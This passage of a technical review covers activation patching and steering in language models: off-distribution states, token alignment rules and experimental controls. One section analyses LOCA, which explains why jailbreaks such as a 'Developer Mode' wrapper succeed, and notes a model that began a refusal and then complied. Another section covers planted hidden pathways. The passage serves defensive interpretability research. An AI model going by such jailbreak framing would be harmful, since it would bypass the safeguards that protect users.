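The text's average therefore moves exactly where the fitted map would send it, however much the tokens vary. But the slope also scales the differences between tokens of the same text, although AcT fitted it to differences between texts. In the example, a slope of 0.7 shrinks the differences between tokens by 30%, whether or not tokens vary less in non-toxic texts. Without the range limit, the map would also lower a token's value from 20 to 17.9, though it is meant to raise values. A plain shift avoids both problems because its slope is 1.

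This could explain why the slope helped so little in AcT and so much in SAKE, which fits and applies its map on last tokens. But SAKE also has a different task and uses the full covariance. The slope may also explain why weighting hurt AcT when adding concepts. As the weight concentrates on fewer desired texts, the desired values vary less and the slope falls. If one text had all the weight, the slope would be zero and every token would get the same value. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

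AcT's range limit creates another mismatch, because the range is computed from averages but applied to single tokens. Suppose the range extends three standard deviations of the averages to each side of their mean, and single-token values spread five times as widely. If the token values are roughly normal, only about 45% of them fall inside the range, and AcT leaves the rest unchanged. Yet Rodríguez and colleagues found that removing the limit made Gemma2-2B worse at predicting ordinary text. This may be because a line fitted on averages is unreliable for more extreme token values, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

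The closest thing to a test is AcT's comparison of ways to reduce a text to one value. In Gemma2-2B, fitting on last tokens cut toxicity to 0.47% but lowered MMLU from 53.1% to 48.5%. Fitting on averages cut toxicity to 0.70% and lowered MMLU to 51.9%. If the wider spread of single tokens were the main problem, fitting on single tokens should have lowered MMLU less than fitting on averages did. However, last tokens are a poor sample of the tokens that the map has to handle, because they often hold punctuation or other unusual content.

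In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) accept the mismatch. They train a classifier on text averages, then apply it to each token and use its output, between 0 and 1, to set how strongly to steer that token. Nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic, and a toxic sentence can begin harmlessly, so they consider the average a more stable signal, "although not optimal". Because the classifier is nonlinear, the cancellation above doesn't apply, and widely spread tokens will tend to push its output towards 0 or 1.

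CHaRS has a related mismatch, since it learns from last-token states but can compute a shift for any token. A token far from every cluster is about equally far from all of them, so it gets roughly the ordinary difference in means. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) also fits on last-token states, then steers the last prompt token and every token the model generates after it. It weakens or switches off the steering when the prompt's last state is unlike the data it was fitted on. This check compares last-token states with each other, but it doesn't cover the generated tokens.

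An experimenter could measure the effect of the mismatch itself by fitting the same map once on text averages and once on randomly chosen single tokens, then applying both versions to every token.

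## How transferred activations leave the model's normal range

A map fitted on averages can turn a single token's state into one the model never produces. Transfers between two prompts carry the same risk. For example, an average of the states at "film" and "was" is probably an unusual state. Transfers can also combine states that no single prompt may produce together, even if every state comes unaltered from a real run. If the state at "book" is copied into a prompt about a lemon, the state itself is normal, but the combination is unusual because the tokens around it still belong to the lemon prompt.

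An unusual state and an unusual combination of states are both off-distribution, but they need different checks. An experimenter can detect an unusual state by comparing it with other states from the same layer. That comparison can miss an unusual combination, because the state at each position may look normal on its own.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common intervention methods often produce unusual states. They tested adding a difference in means, copying a subspace learned by DAS, and rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a sum of a few learned features. They compared patched and natural states using the earth mover's distance, an optimal-transport measure of the least movement needed to turn one collection of states into another. For all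 three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline from comparing natural states with each other. The researchers add that this alone does not invalidate the methods.

Copying only part of a state makes leaving the normal range almost unavoidable. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. A patch that takes the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that for any shape except a box aligned with the copied entries, some pair of states causes this problem. Copying complete states avoids it, so ordinary patching at one token risks only unusual combinations of normal states.

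### Mixing states

A weighted average of states is usually shorter than the states themselves. If all the source states have norm $R$ and every pair has cosine $c$, an average with weights $w_j$ has norm

$$R\,\sqrt{c + (1-c)\textstyle\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

For equal weights, the sum of squares is $1/m$. The table gives the norm of the average as a fraction of $R$:

| States averaged | Cosine 0 | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.9 |
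|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Mean broadcasting shrinks states the most. Softmax weights at a high temperature and transport with a large $\varepsilon$ shrink them almost as much, while copying a single state does not shrink it.

Shrinking a state's norm barely affects what the next layer computes from it, because modern models normalize the state before each attention or feed-forward part, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. But each part adds its output to the shrunken state. If a state's norm falls from 100 to 50 and the next part adds a vector of norm 10, that vector's norm is 20% of the state's instead of 10%. The remaining layers therefore dilute the transferred content faster, so shrinkage should matter more for transfers in early layers than for those near the output. An experimenter can detect shrinkage by comparing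 norms and correct it by rescaling the state.

Rescaling doesn't correct the direction. If natural states form two separate clusters, an average of one state from each lies in the gap between them, even after rescaling. If states lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore steers along a curve fitted to natural states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along the curve, using states that encode a number distribution with a mean between 300 and 700. Straight-line steering pushed the model's predictions far from the intended distributions, while following the curve kept them much closer.

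An experimenter can detect this problem by collecting states from ordinary text at the same layer and measuring the distance from each transferred state to the nearest collected state. The baseline is the distance from each collected state to its own nearest neighbour in the collection.

### The first token

The first token can reverse the usual effect of averaging and make the mean longer than an ordinary state. Suppose the first state in a 12-token prompt has norm 100 and the others have norm 1. The first state contributes a vector of norm 8.3 to the mean, and the other eleven together contribute at most 0.9. Mean broadcasting would then give every target position a vector seven to nine times as long as an ordinary state, in nearly the same direction as the first state.

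Matching by dot product has a similar problem. If the first source state has a norm of 100, its score with a target state of norm 1 is 10 even when their cosine is 0.1. A source state of norm 1 that matches the target well, with a cosine of 0.9, scores 0.9. At a temperature of 1, the first token receives about 9,000 times as much weight as the good match. As with transport, leaving the first token out of both prompts avoids the problem, and this loses nothing if the prompts begin with the same token.

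The first token also matters because many attention heads direct much of their attention to it even when it is irrelevant to the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Earlier work linked this pattern to very large residual-stream states. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, measure it by counting the heads in which later tokens give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. They count the sink as formed at the first layer where at least half the heads pass this threshold. In Qwen3, this happened at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. A transfer at layer 5 could therefore mix states from a prompt whose sink has formed with states from one whose sink has not.

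Yang and Song also edited how a prompt's states varied around their average, without changing the average. Compared with random edits of the same size, these edits weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS. The effects were small, and the study did not transfer states between prompts. But mixing source states also changes how states vary across tokens, so it could disturb the sink even if the first token keeps its own state. Comparing attention to the first token with and without the transfer would show whether it does.

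### Traces of the old position and prefix

A state copied from position 8 to position 290 can still contain information about position 8. This is most direct in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its token embeddings. Llama and Qwen models apply position inside attention, so they treat a moved state as being at its new position. The state still contains what the model computed from the preceding tokens in the original prompt.

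Some of that information makes sense only in the source prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that a state can encode a place in a list. If a state encoded "the tenth person" and the target prompt listed only four people, it would refer to no one. The state would still look normal compared with other states from that layer.

Resampling, softmax matching and transport are most prone to this problem because they can move states far from their original positions. Blending makes it worse by mixing information about several positions. Last-to-last copying, by contrast, keeps the state at the end of the prompt, though its distance from the start may change.

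One way to measure the effect is to add an irrelevant sentence before the target prompt, run the longer prompt, and copy the activations at the original words back to the same words in the original prompt. Since the words match, any change in the output must come from the added sentence and the shift in position.

### What remains of the target prompt

When an experimenter patches only some positions, the other positions still represent the target prompt, and so do the earlier layers at the patched positions. At every layer, the model stores a key and a value for each token. The key helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value holds the information they copy from it. A patch to the output of layer 15 changes the keys and values from layer 16 onwards but leaves those in the first 15 layers unchanged. As the model generates each new token, it then uses information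 about the lemon in the lower layers and about the book in the upper ones.

For prompts of equal length, replacing the whole residual stream makes the model behave exactly as it would on the source prompt, but only for the next token. Tokens generated after that also attend to the old keys and values in the lower layers, so the exact match described earlier does not extend to them.

Leftover information most affects single-position patches in late layers. An experimenter can test for it by extending the patch to neighbouring tokens or to the stored keys and values. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a related comparison, replacing the last token's state at a chosen layer and every later layer but leaving earlier positions unchanged. This prevents later layers from using neighbouring tokens to rebuild the last token's old state.

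Changing more positions does not always help, as Peng and Nuchged (2026) found in *Represented but Ignored*. They studied models that take speech as input and asked whether a speaker was, for example, happy or sad. They paired recordings that had the same speaker and the same or nearly the same words but a different tone, and patched late-layer states from one run into the other. They replaced only the state from which the model produces its answer in one experiment, and the states at all positions in another. The table shows the change in the log-odds of the answer "question", "happy" or "angry". The first number in each cell should be positive, because the source recording had that property, and the second should be negative.

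| Model and choice | Answer position only | All positions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, question or statement | +1.15 / −1.15 | +1.15 / −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, happy or sad | +3.23 / −3.17 | +1.12 / −1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, angry or neutral | +3.37 / −3.38 | +3.23 / −1.20 |
| Phi-4, question or statement | +1.69 / −1.80 | +3.19 / +1.65 |
| Phi-4, happy or sad | +1.00 / −1.08 | −0.10 / −2.89 |
| Phi-4, angry or neutral | +0.54 / −0.47 | −0.37 / −0.46 |

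Patching the answer position worked almost equally well in both directions. Patching all positions was less symmetric, and three of the twelve shifts had the wrong sign. Only one of these three was clearly different from zero. In that case, patching states from statements into Phi-4 made the answer "question" more likely.

Peng and Nuchged take this as further evidence that the relevant information is at the answer position. But if the paired recordings had the same number of tokens, replacing every state would give exactly the source's answer, and the two shifts, averaged over the same pairs, would be equal and opposite. The observed shifts were not, which suggests that some states were missing or in the wrong place, probably because two recordings of a sentence rarely last equally long. An experimenter can check an alignment by swapping the source and target and seeing whether the effect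 reverses.

### Copies of one state

Copying one source state to many positions can make its information count too much. Suppose an attention head gives a state an unnormalized weight of 1 and all other positions a total of 9, so the state receives 10% of the attention. If nine more copies replace positions that the head had mostly ignored, the ten copies together receive 10/19, or about 53%, even though they contain no more information than one. In practice, the copies' different positions would make their weights somewhat unequal.

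Mean broadcasting is the extreme case of repetition, since it puts the same vector at every target position. A sharp softmax with no limit on column totals can come close. Stretching a 12-token request over a 300-token jailbreak by nearest-token resampling makes about 25 copies of each state. Even transport with fixed column totals has to reuse source states when the target is much longer than the source.

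Models can also use repetition as information. Zhang and Nanda discuss heads in GPT-2 small that detect when a name occurs twice, which helps the model identify who received something in a sentence about two people. Copying one name's state to two positions could trigger such a head in a later layer. To check whether duplication has an effect, an experimenter can add up the attention that all the copies receive, then repeat the transfer with only one copy.

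### The subspace illusion

Copying part of a state can also change the output through a direction the model does not normally use for the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose a state has two entries and the rest of the model uses only the second. The source state is (1, 0) and the target state is (−1, 0). The first entry distinguishes the prompts, but the second is always 0, so copying the whole source state doesn't change the output.

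Now suppose the experimenter copies only the component along the diagonal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. This component is 0.71 in the source and −0.71 in the target. Replacing the target's component with the source's adds (1, 1) to the target state, which becomes (0, 1). The second entry has changed from 0 to 1, so the output changes. The diagonal direction then appears to encode the concept, although the model doesn't use the difference between the two prompts.

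Makelov and colleagues found signs of this in how GPT-2 processes sentences about two named people. DAS found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed very little to the task. They also found another direction for the same information, and it passed further checks. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than the inside of a feed-forward layer.

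In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the test and the evidence. Makelov and colleagues suspect an illusion when removing the part of the direction that the next layer ignores also removes most of the patch's effect. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a small network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. Yet removing the ignored part of that unit's direction removes 80% of the effect, so patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test can therefore reject a genuine direction.

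They also point out that the feed-forward patches in Makelov and colleagues' experiment produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had relied mainly on the change in the gap between the two names' scores. This seriously weakens the evidence for how often the illusion occurs, but the two-entry example still shows that it can occur.

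Patching complete states can produce a similar effect across positions. Suppose a property raises an answer's score through one token and lowers it by the same amount through another. Patching both tokens leaves the score unchanged, while patching only one has a strong effect. Neither state is unusual by itself, but the two normally change together, and patching only one changes it without the other.

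### False positives and false negatives

An off-distribution patch can produce the expected answer for reasons unrelated to the transferred information. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, found an example while testing which layers matter most for mathematics. At every layer in either the first or the last third of the model, they replaced 20% of the state at each position with the average state at that position over the same collection of texts. They then checked which token the model predicted three places beyond the text it had seen.

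Blending activations in the last third of the layers raised three models' accuracy on spaces in school mathematics solutions from about 2% to 79–95%. Accuracy rose because the models now predicted a single space at 70–91% of positions, whatever the right answer was. On Wikipedia text, they tended to predict a comma or "and" instead.

Removing the spaces reversed the sign of the main result. The scores comparing damage from early and late blending had been +0.025, +0.043 and +0.042 in the three models, which seemed to show that early layers were especially important for mathematics. They became −0.025, −0.033 and −0.013. An experimenter who measures only whether a patch makes one answer more likely could make the same mistake if the damaged model favours that answer.

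The blending was also stronger than 20% suggests, because it was repeated at about nine successive layers in Qwen2.5-7B. If those layers simply passed on a state's difference from the average, only $0.8^9$, or 13%, of that difference would remain. In another version, Li and colleagues blended in states from a single text and left any positions past its end unchanged, so a longer text had altered states at the front and its own states at the end.

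A patch can also activate units that stay inactive on ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with a unit that activates only when the sum of a state's first two entries exceeds the sum of its last two. The unit is inactive for both natural states of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and for both of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The class-A mean minus the class-B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates the unit. The network then outputs A only because of this unit, which is inactive for natural examples of A.

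In an extended version of this network, the same patch gives A in some contexts and an unrelated third answer in others. A patch that looks successful on the test prompts can therefore fail elsewhere. One check is to apply it to unrelated text and compare the next-token probabilities before and after, $p$ and $p'$, using the KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}.$$

A large value shows that the patch affects much more than the intended property.

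False negatives are also possible. The transferred state may contain the right information in a form that later layers cannot use, or unpatched tokens may supply the old answer again. Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that normally inactive backup components can take over when a patch disturbs the usual ones. The sign of an effect can be wrong too. When Zhang and Nanda used random noise to disrupt a repeated name, a head that normally helps GPT-2 small appeared to hurt it. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern.

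An experimenter can distinguish damage from a real lack of effect by transferring states from another prompt with the same property and answer as the target. The answer should stay the same, so a fall in its probability indicates damage. If this control causes little damage and the main transfer still has no effect, the negative result is more convincing.

### When the departure is harmless

Some departures from the normal range have no effect because the rest of the model's computation doesn't depend on them. GPT-2 subtracts the average of a state's entries before each attention or feed-forward part uses the state, so adding the same number to all 1,600 entries of a GPT-2 XL state doesn't change the output, even if the new state is far from any natural one. Llama 2's normalization doesn't subtract the average, so the same change could affect its output.

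A change can also be harmless if later layers use only part of the information in the state. For example, if they respond only to whether an entry is positive, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect, even if 1 never occurs naturally alongside the state's other entries.

Whether a departure is harmless also depends on what the experimenter wants to show. Activating a silent unit undermines a claim about how the model normally reaches an answer. It may be acceptable if the experimenter only wants to change the answer, as long as the change also works in other contexts.

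### Why distance is not enough

Grant and colleagues try to prevent harmful departures by training DAS with a penalty on the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a synthetic test, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. But an average can fall between clusters, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

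*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance from natural states, which accounts for how much those states vary in each direction, is above 2. For normally distributed states with $d$ entries, the average squared distance is $d$, so a typical natural state with 1,600 entries has a distance of about 40. Unless the distance is adjusted for the number of entries, a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything. The library then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs, but this rule cannot distinguish a large genuine effect from a large false one.

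Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models, then tested how well distance and other measures could identify which patches depended on them, among patches that produced the expected answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. Patches that used a hidden pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural states than those that used the normal mechanism. One possible reason is that a small change to the activations can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while the normal mechanism needs a larger one.

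Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patch while keeping every later feed-forward neuron within its range in natural runs that give the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. Comparing whole activity patterns with similar natural ones raised the score to 0.73–0.85 in the two Pythia models, but it remained at 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

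The range test flagged almost no standard patches in the unmodified models, but each of those patches changed only one position, and the test covered only neurons at the last token. The result is therefore weak evidence that transferring a whole sequence keeps activations in their normal range, because activations at any of the positions can combine in unusual ways.

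## Does the choice of alignment change the result?

Kumar and Ahuja tested token matching directly in their study of jailbreaks and found that matching at random worked as well as either of two more sensible rules. In a study of image models, however, the matching rule made a large difference.

### How LOCA works

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA (for "local, causal"), finds a small set of changes to a model's activations that makes the model refuse a jailbreak that had succeeded. These changes serve as an explanation of why that jailbreak worked. The source prompt is the plain harmful request, and the target prompt is the jailbreak.

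LOCA divides each chat prompt into system text, user text and closing tokens. It ignores the system text and matches the closing tokens one to one, since they are the same in every prompt. The user texts differ in length, so LOCA resamples the states of the plain request by index, repeating some if the jailbreak is longer and skipping some if it is shorter.

Each change copies only the part of a state that lies along one direction $v$, taken from a sparse autoencoder. If $s_{m(i)}$ is the source state matched to target position $i$ and $v$ has length 1, the change is

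$$t_i \leftarrow t_i + v\,\big(v\cdot s_{m(i)} - v\cdot t_i\big).$$

To choose a token and a direction, LOCA estimates how much each possible change would reduce $D$, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities for the plain request and those for the jailbreak:

$$\Delta D \approx \big(v\cdot\nabla_{t_i} D\big)\,\big(v\cdot s_{m(i)} - v\cdot t_i\big).$$

LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, reruns the model, recalculates every estimate and repeats, up to 20 times.

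On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with about 6 to 8 changes on average in the early layers, and its success rate reached 100% at layer 7. It needed about 9 changes in Gemma-3-27B (from layer 36 on), 12 in Gemma-2-2B (by layer 10) and 10 in Qwen3-8B (at layer 22). Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, generally failed even after 20 changes. They used the same token matching as LOCA, so the matching does not explain LOCA's advantage.

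"Restored refusal" here means only that the first token of the model's answer matched the first token of its original refusal, often "I". In Llama, 102 of 1,018 successful jailbreaks already began with the same word as the refusal. One answer started with "I cannot fulfill your request" and then complied in "Developer Mode". Kumar and Ahuja also graded complete answers for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA again beat the earlier methods, but they did not use this check to compare matching rules.

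### Why random matching might work

Kumar and Ahuja repeated the Llama experiment with two other rules for the user text, matching tokens by the cosine similarity of their states and matching them at random. Both rules performed about as well as resampling. Kumar and Ahuja call the success of random matching counterintuitive and suggest that most user tokens in the plain request lie in the same "safety" subspace, so any of them would work.

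In the formula, the matching affects a change only through the number $v\cdot s_{m(i)}$. If this number is about the same for every user token in the plain request, it hardly matters which token is matched.

However, the causal mask makes it unlikely that every user token carries a signal of harm. One request in the study asks for household items that can be used to make a lethal poison. "Lethal" and "poison" are the last two of its 18 words, so the states at the first 16 words cannot contain any information about them.

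The closing tokens may instead account for much of the effect. All three versions matched them exactly, and by the middle layers LOCA chose them for a large share of its changes. This explanation is weaker at layer 3, where LOCA mostly chose user tokens. But the published breakdown of LOCA's choices covers only resampling, and LOCA may choose the closing tokens more often when the other matches are random.

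Changing user tokens may also work by removing something from the jailbreak, and almost any token from a plain request could do that. Kumar and Ahuja describe one jailbreak in detail, a request for illegal firearms wrapped in "Developer Mode" instructions. At layer 11, two changes restored refusal. One strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests at the closing token "assistant". The other weakened a direction associated with requests for code at a punctuation mark in the user text. At layer 3, restoring refusal took five changes, and the three made to user tokens all weakened a direction. A plain question about firearms probably contains little that resembles a request for code, so any of its tokens would work equally well for this purpose. This is only one example, though.

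Finally, LOCA's search may make up for bad matches. The autoencoder has more than 100,000 directions, so a jailbreak with several hundred tokens has tens of millions of possible changes. Random matching pairs each source state with many target positions, and LOCA can pick the few pairs that happen to be useful. A method that used every pair could not leave out the bad matches.

Three experiments would help to separate these explanations. All of them use random matching for the user tokens:

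| If this explanation is right | Change user tokens only | Take user states from a harmless request | Keep the tokens and directions chosen under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety subspace | Still works | Fails | Still works |
| Closing tokens | Fails | Still works | Still works |
| Removal of jailbreak content | Still works | Still works | Still works |
| Search over many pairs | Still works | Unclear | Fails |

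In the second experiment, the closing tokens would still get their states from the harmful request. In the third, the experimenter would rematch the tokens without letting LOCA search again. More than one explanation could be right, and the answer may differ between layers, so each experiment should cover early and middle layers separately.

### When spatial layout matters

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with image models in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*. A task vector is the change in a model's weights produced by training it on a new task. To move a task vector to a model of a different width, they run both models on the same images and find the rotations that best map one model's activations onto the other's. This requires knowing which states correspond.

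The two models each cut an image into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token, but their grids can differ in size. Rinaldi and colleagues compared three ways to handle this difference. The first averages all the patches of an image into one vector. The second puts the patches in a single line, row by row, and interpolates along it. The third keeps the grid and interpolates in two dimensions. The table gives average accuracy on eight image-classification datasets for different numbers of images used to estimate the rotations. Without a task vector, the receiving model scored 67.40%.

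| Alignment | 32 images | 64 images | 160 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over patches | 68.19% | 68.44% | 69.34% |
| One-dimensional interpolation | 68.23% | 68.96% | 69.88% |
| Two-dimensional interpolation | 73.30% | 74.38% | 76.34% |

Interpolating image patches in one dimension can mix states from opposite sides of the image. For example, suppose the source has 3 × 3 patches and the target has 2 × 2. The target's top-right patch is the second of four, which corresponds to position 3.67 of nine in the source. It therefore gets one third of its state from the source's top-right patch and two thirds from the leftmost patch in the next row.

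Averaging is also at a disadvantage because it leaves only one vector per image for estimating the rotations. But one-dimensional interpolation keeps a full set of patches and performed barely better, so the number of vectors cannot explain the whole gap.

The benefit varied by dataset. With 32 images, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 62.9% with one-dimensional interpolation and 76.6% with two-dimensional interpolation. On car models, all three methods scored 88.9%, but there was little room for improvement.

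Rinaldi and colleagues' experiment depends on the matching much more than LOCA does. Every pair of patches contributes to the estimated rotations, so no later search can undo the errors from bad pairs. A correct matching exists because both models see the same image, but two differently worded prompts may not have one. Rinaldi and colleagues align patches across models only to estimate the rotations, so they never put one input's activations into a run on another. Their text experiments needed no interpolation because the language models could read inputs of equal length.

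### Evidence from language tasks

No published study seems to compare averaging, attention-style matching and optimal transport between the tokens of two prompts on the same language task. Steering studies that compare transport with a difference in means, such as Dixon and colleagues', first average each text's activations over its tokens, so they don't test ways of matching tokens. HyperDAS outperformed a hand-picked position, but it also adapted its subspace to each example, so the gain may not be due to the choice of position. Haklay and colleagues found that scores can cancel across positions, but this concerns how to combine measurements, not how to match tokens.

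The closest comparison covers only the source side. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 ways of reducing a text to one vector on 17 concepts and three models, keeping the texts and each model's layer fixed. The detection score is the probability that a simple classifier ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| How the text becomes one vector | Detection score |
|---|---|
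| Hierarchical windows (the best method) | 0.780 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.770 |
| Plain average | 0.770 |
| Random choice | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| First token | 0.502 |

A random choice came within 0.005 of the plain average. But the overall averages understate some differences. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best method beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Four of the hardest concepts scored only 0.39 to 0.41, which is below chance, and the methods differed little on them.

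In steering, the methods differed by only 0.005 to 0.015 in how much of the concept appeared in the output, which Agarwal considers barely distinguishable from noise. The attention-weighted vectors had almost no steering effect on Llama and Gemma, although they worked well for detection. Classifier performance on the resulting vector is therefore a poor basis for choosing an alignment. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averaging matched a reference set of representations better than attention-based pooling did, but only for generated tokens, not for prompt tokens. It did not include a causal test.

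The choice of weights can matter a great deal when a single vector has to carry a specific instruction. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026) replaced the instruction "Give me the capital city of a country I name" with one weighted sum of its activations, placed at a single token before the name of a country. Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital 56.4% of the time when the weights rose steadily from the first token to the last. Weighting only "capital", "city" and the final colon raised this to 80.2%, and combining the two weightings raised it to 85.1%.

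The recipe scales the vector to a fixed length before inserting it, so the gain comes from the vector's direction. But Ardoin and colleagues picked the important tokens by hand for this one prompt, and the same recipe got only about 5.9% on the chat version of the model. A small network that learned the weights worked much better there, reaching 85.35% on new wordings of eight tasks, compared with 86.92% for the full instruction and 34.03% for no instruction. They did not test a plain average or transport.

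### Controls for a fair comparison

A random control should keep everything about an alignment except the matches. An experimenter can compute the alignment matrix as usual and then shuffle its rows, so that each target position gets the mixture meant for another. This preserves how sharp the weights are and how much each source token contributes in total. If the experimenter compared a soft mixture with random copies of single states, any difference could come from the mixing rather than the matching. Shuffling doesn't change mean broadcasting, because its rows are all the same.

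Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models examples of three-token patterns such as ABA and asked them to complete another. Wessel then copied the outputs of selected attention heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, matching positions by their role in the pattern. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%, even though the source prompt had 65 tokens and the target prompt had 11.

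To find out what one group of heads had transferred, Wessel used a shuffled-token donor, a source prompt with the same rule as the target but entirely different tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised ABA accuracy to 83%, the same as a matched source, which shared the target's tokens. It had 69% of the matched source's effect in Gemma-2-2B and 52% in Qwen3-4B. The heads in Llama therefore seem to carry the rule almost independently of the words, so an alignment that matches identical words should have little advantage there. Showing that the transferred content matters at all also requires a source with a different rule. When the target contained no examples, the same target prompt gave A or B depending on which rule the source followed.

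Random matching can have a large effect because it makes larger changes. In the toy case, copying the right source state to the first target position changes that position by a vector of length 1, while copying the wrong one changes it by a vector of length 2.24. An experimenter can control for this by rescaling the change $r_i - t_i$ to a common length, but this can mean the same total length or the same length at each position.

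Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, found that this choice can change the conclusion. They computed patches in two ways for sentences that call for "is" or "are", then rescaled the second kind to match the first. When they matched total length, the second kind failed in 11 of the 175 transfers where the first succeeded, and succeeded in one where the first failed. When they instead matched how much each patch changed the output probabilities, both kinds gave the same outcomes.

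On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", the two kinds of patch agreed most closely when they had equal vector length at each token position. They pointed in nearly the same direction but distributed their length differently over the tokens. Patches from different alignments are likely to differ in the same way, so equal length at each position is probably the best default. Matching the change in output is riskier as the main control, because it can equalise part of the effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

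Each alignment must also change the same number of positions, but some methods leave some positions unchanged. To ensure this, the experimenter can fix one set of positions and apply every alignment there.

Every method should also leave out the first token. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a plain average over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, because one early token dominated the average.

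One easy check is to use the target prompt as its own source. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) did this with 320 galaxies and reproduced every prediction exactly, which confirmed that the patching code worked. The same check also measures how much an alignment method distorts states by mixing them. Resampling by index and transport without entropy return every state unchanged, but averaging and softmax matching do not. In the toy case, a softmax over dot products at a temperature of 1 changes the first target state from (1, 0) to (0.69, 0.31), even though the source and target are identical.

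### A test that would settle it

The comparison needs prompts of different lengths for which the experimenter knows the right matching. One way to make them is to add a clause to one of two equal-length prompts. For example, the source could begin "Ann loves pie. Joe loves jam." and the target "Ann loves ale. Joe, who lives next door, loves tea." Each prompt then ends with a question about what Ann loves. Every source token has a known counterpart in the target, where only the extra clause is unmatched. If an early-layer transfer of the facts works, the answer changes from "ale" to "pie". If it mixes up the two people, the answer may be "jam".

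The methods to compare are resampling, averaging, softmax matching, transport, shuffled versions of each, and the known matching. Each method would compute its alignment from the complete prompts but change only the tokens that have a counterpart, leaving the question unchanged. Softmax matching and transport should use the same similarity scores and temperature. The experimenter should choose all settings on separate prompts and not search for the best positions afterwards.

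If $E$ is the share of prompts on which a method produces the intended answer, its score is

$$\frac{E_{\text{method}} - E_{\text{shuffled}}}{E_{\text{known}} - E_{\text{shuffled}}}.$$

For example, if the known matching succeeds on 80% of prompts, the shuffled version on 20% and the method on 65%, the score is 0.75. An experimenter would need about 390 prompt pairs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, or probably fewer if every method runs on the same pairs.

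The experimenter should then repeat the test with longer added clauses and with a property of the whole text, such as its language. Resampling should get worse as the clause grows, while similarity matching may not. For the language of the text, averaging should do about as well as the known matching. If shuffled alignments did as well as the known matching on the facts about Ann and Joe, that would be much stronger evidence that the choice of alignment doesn't matter than LOCA's ablation is.

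## Steering one prompt with activations from another

The test with Ann and Joe compares two prompts that the experimenter already has. In steering, the experimenter usually makes the vector first and later applies it to other people's prompts, without knowing their wording or length in advance. The target also gets longer with each token the model generates, and none of these new tokens has a counterpart in the source prompt.

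### Alignment after generation starts

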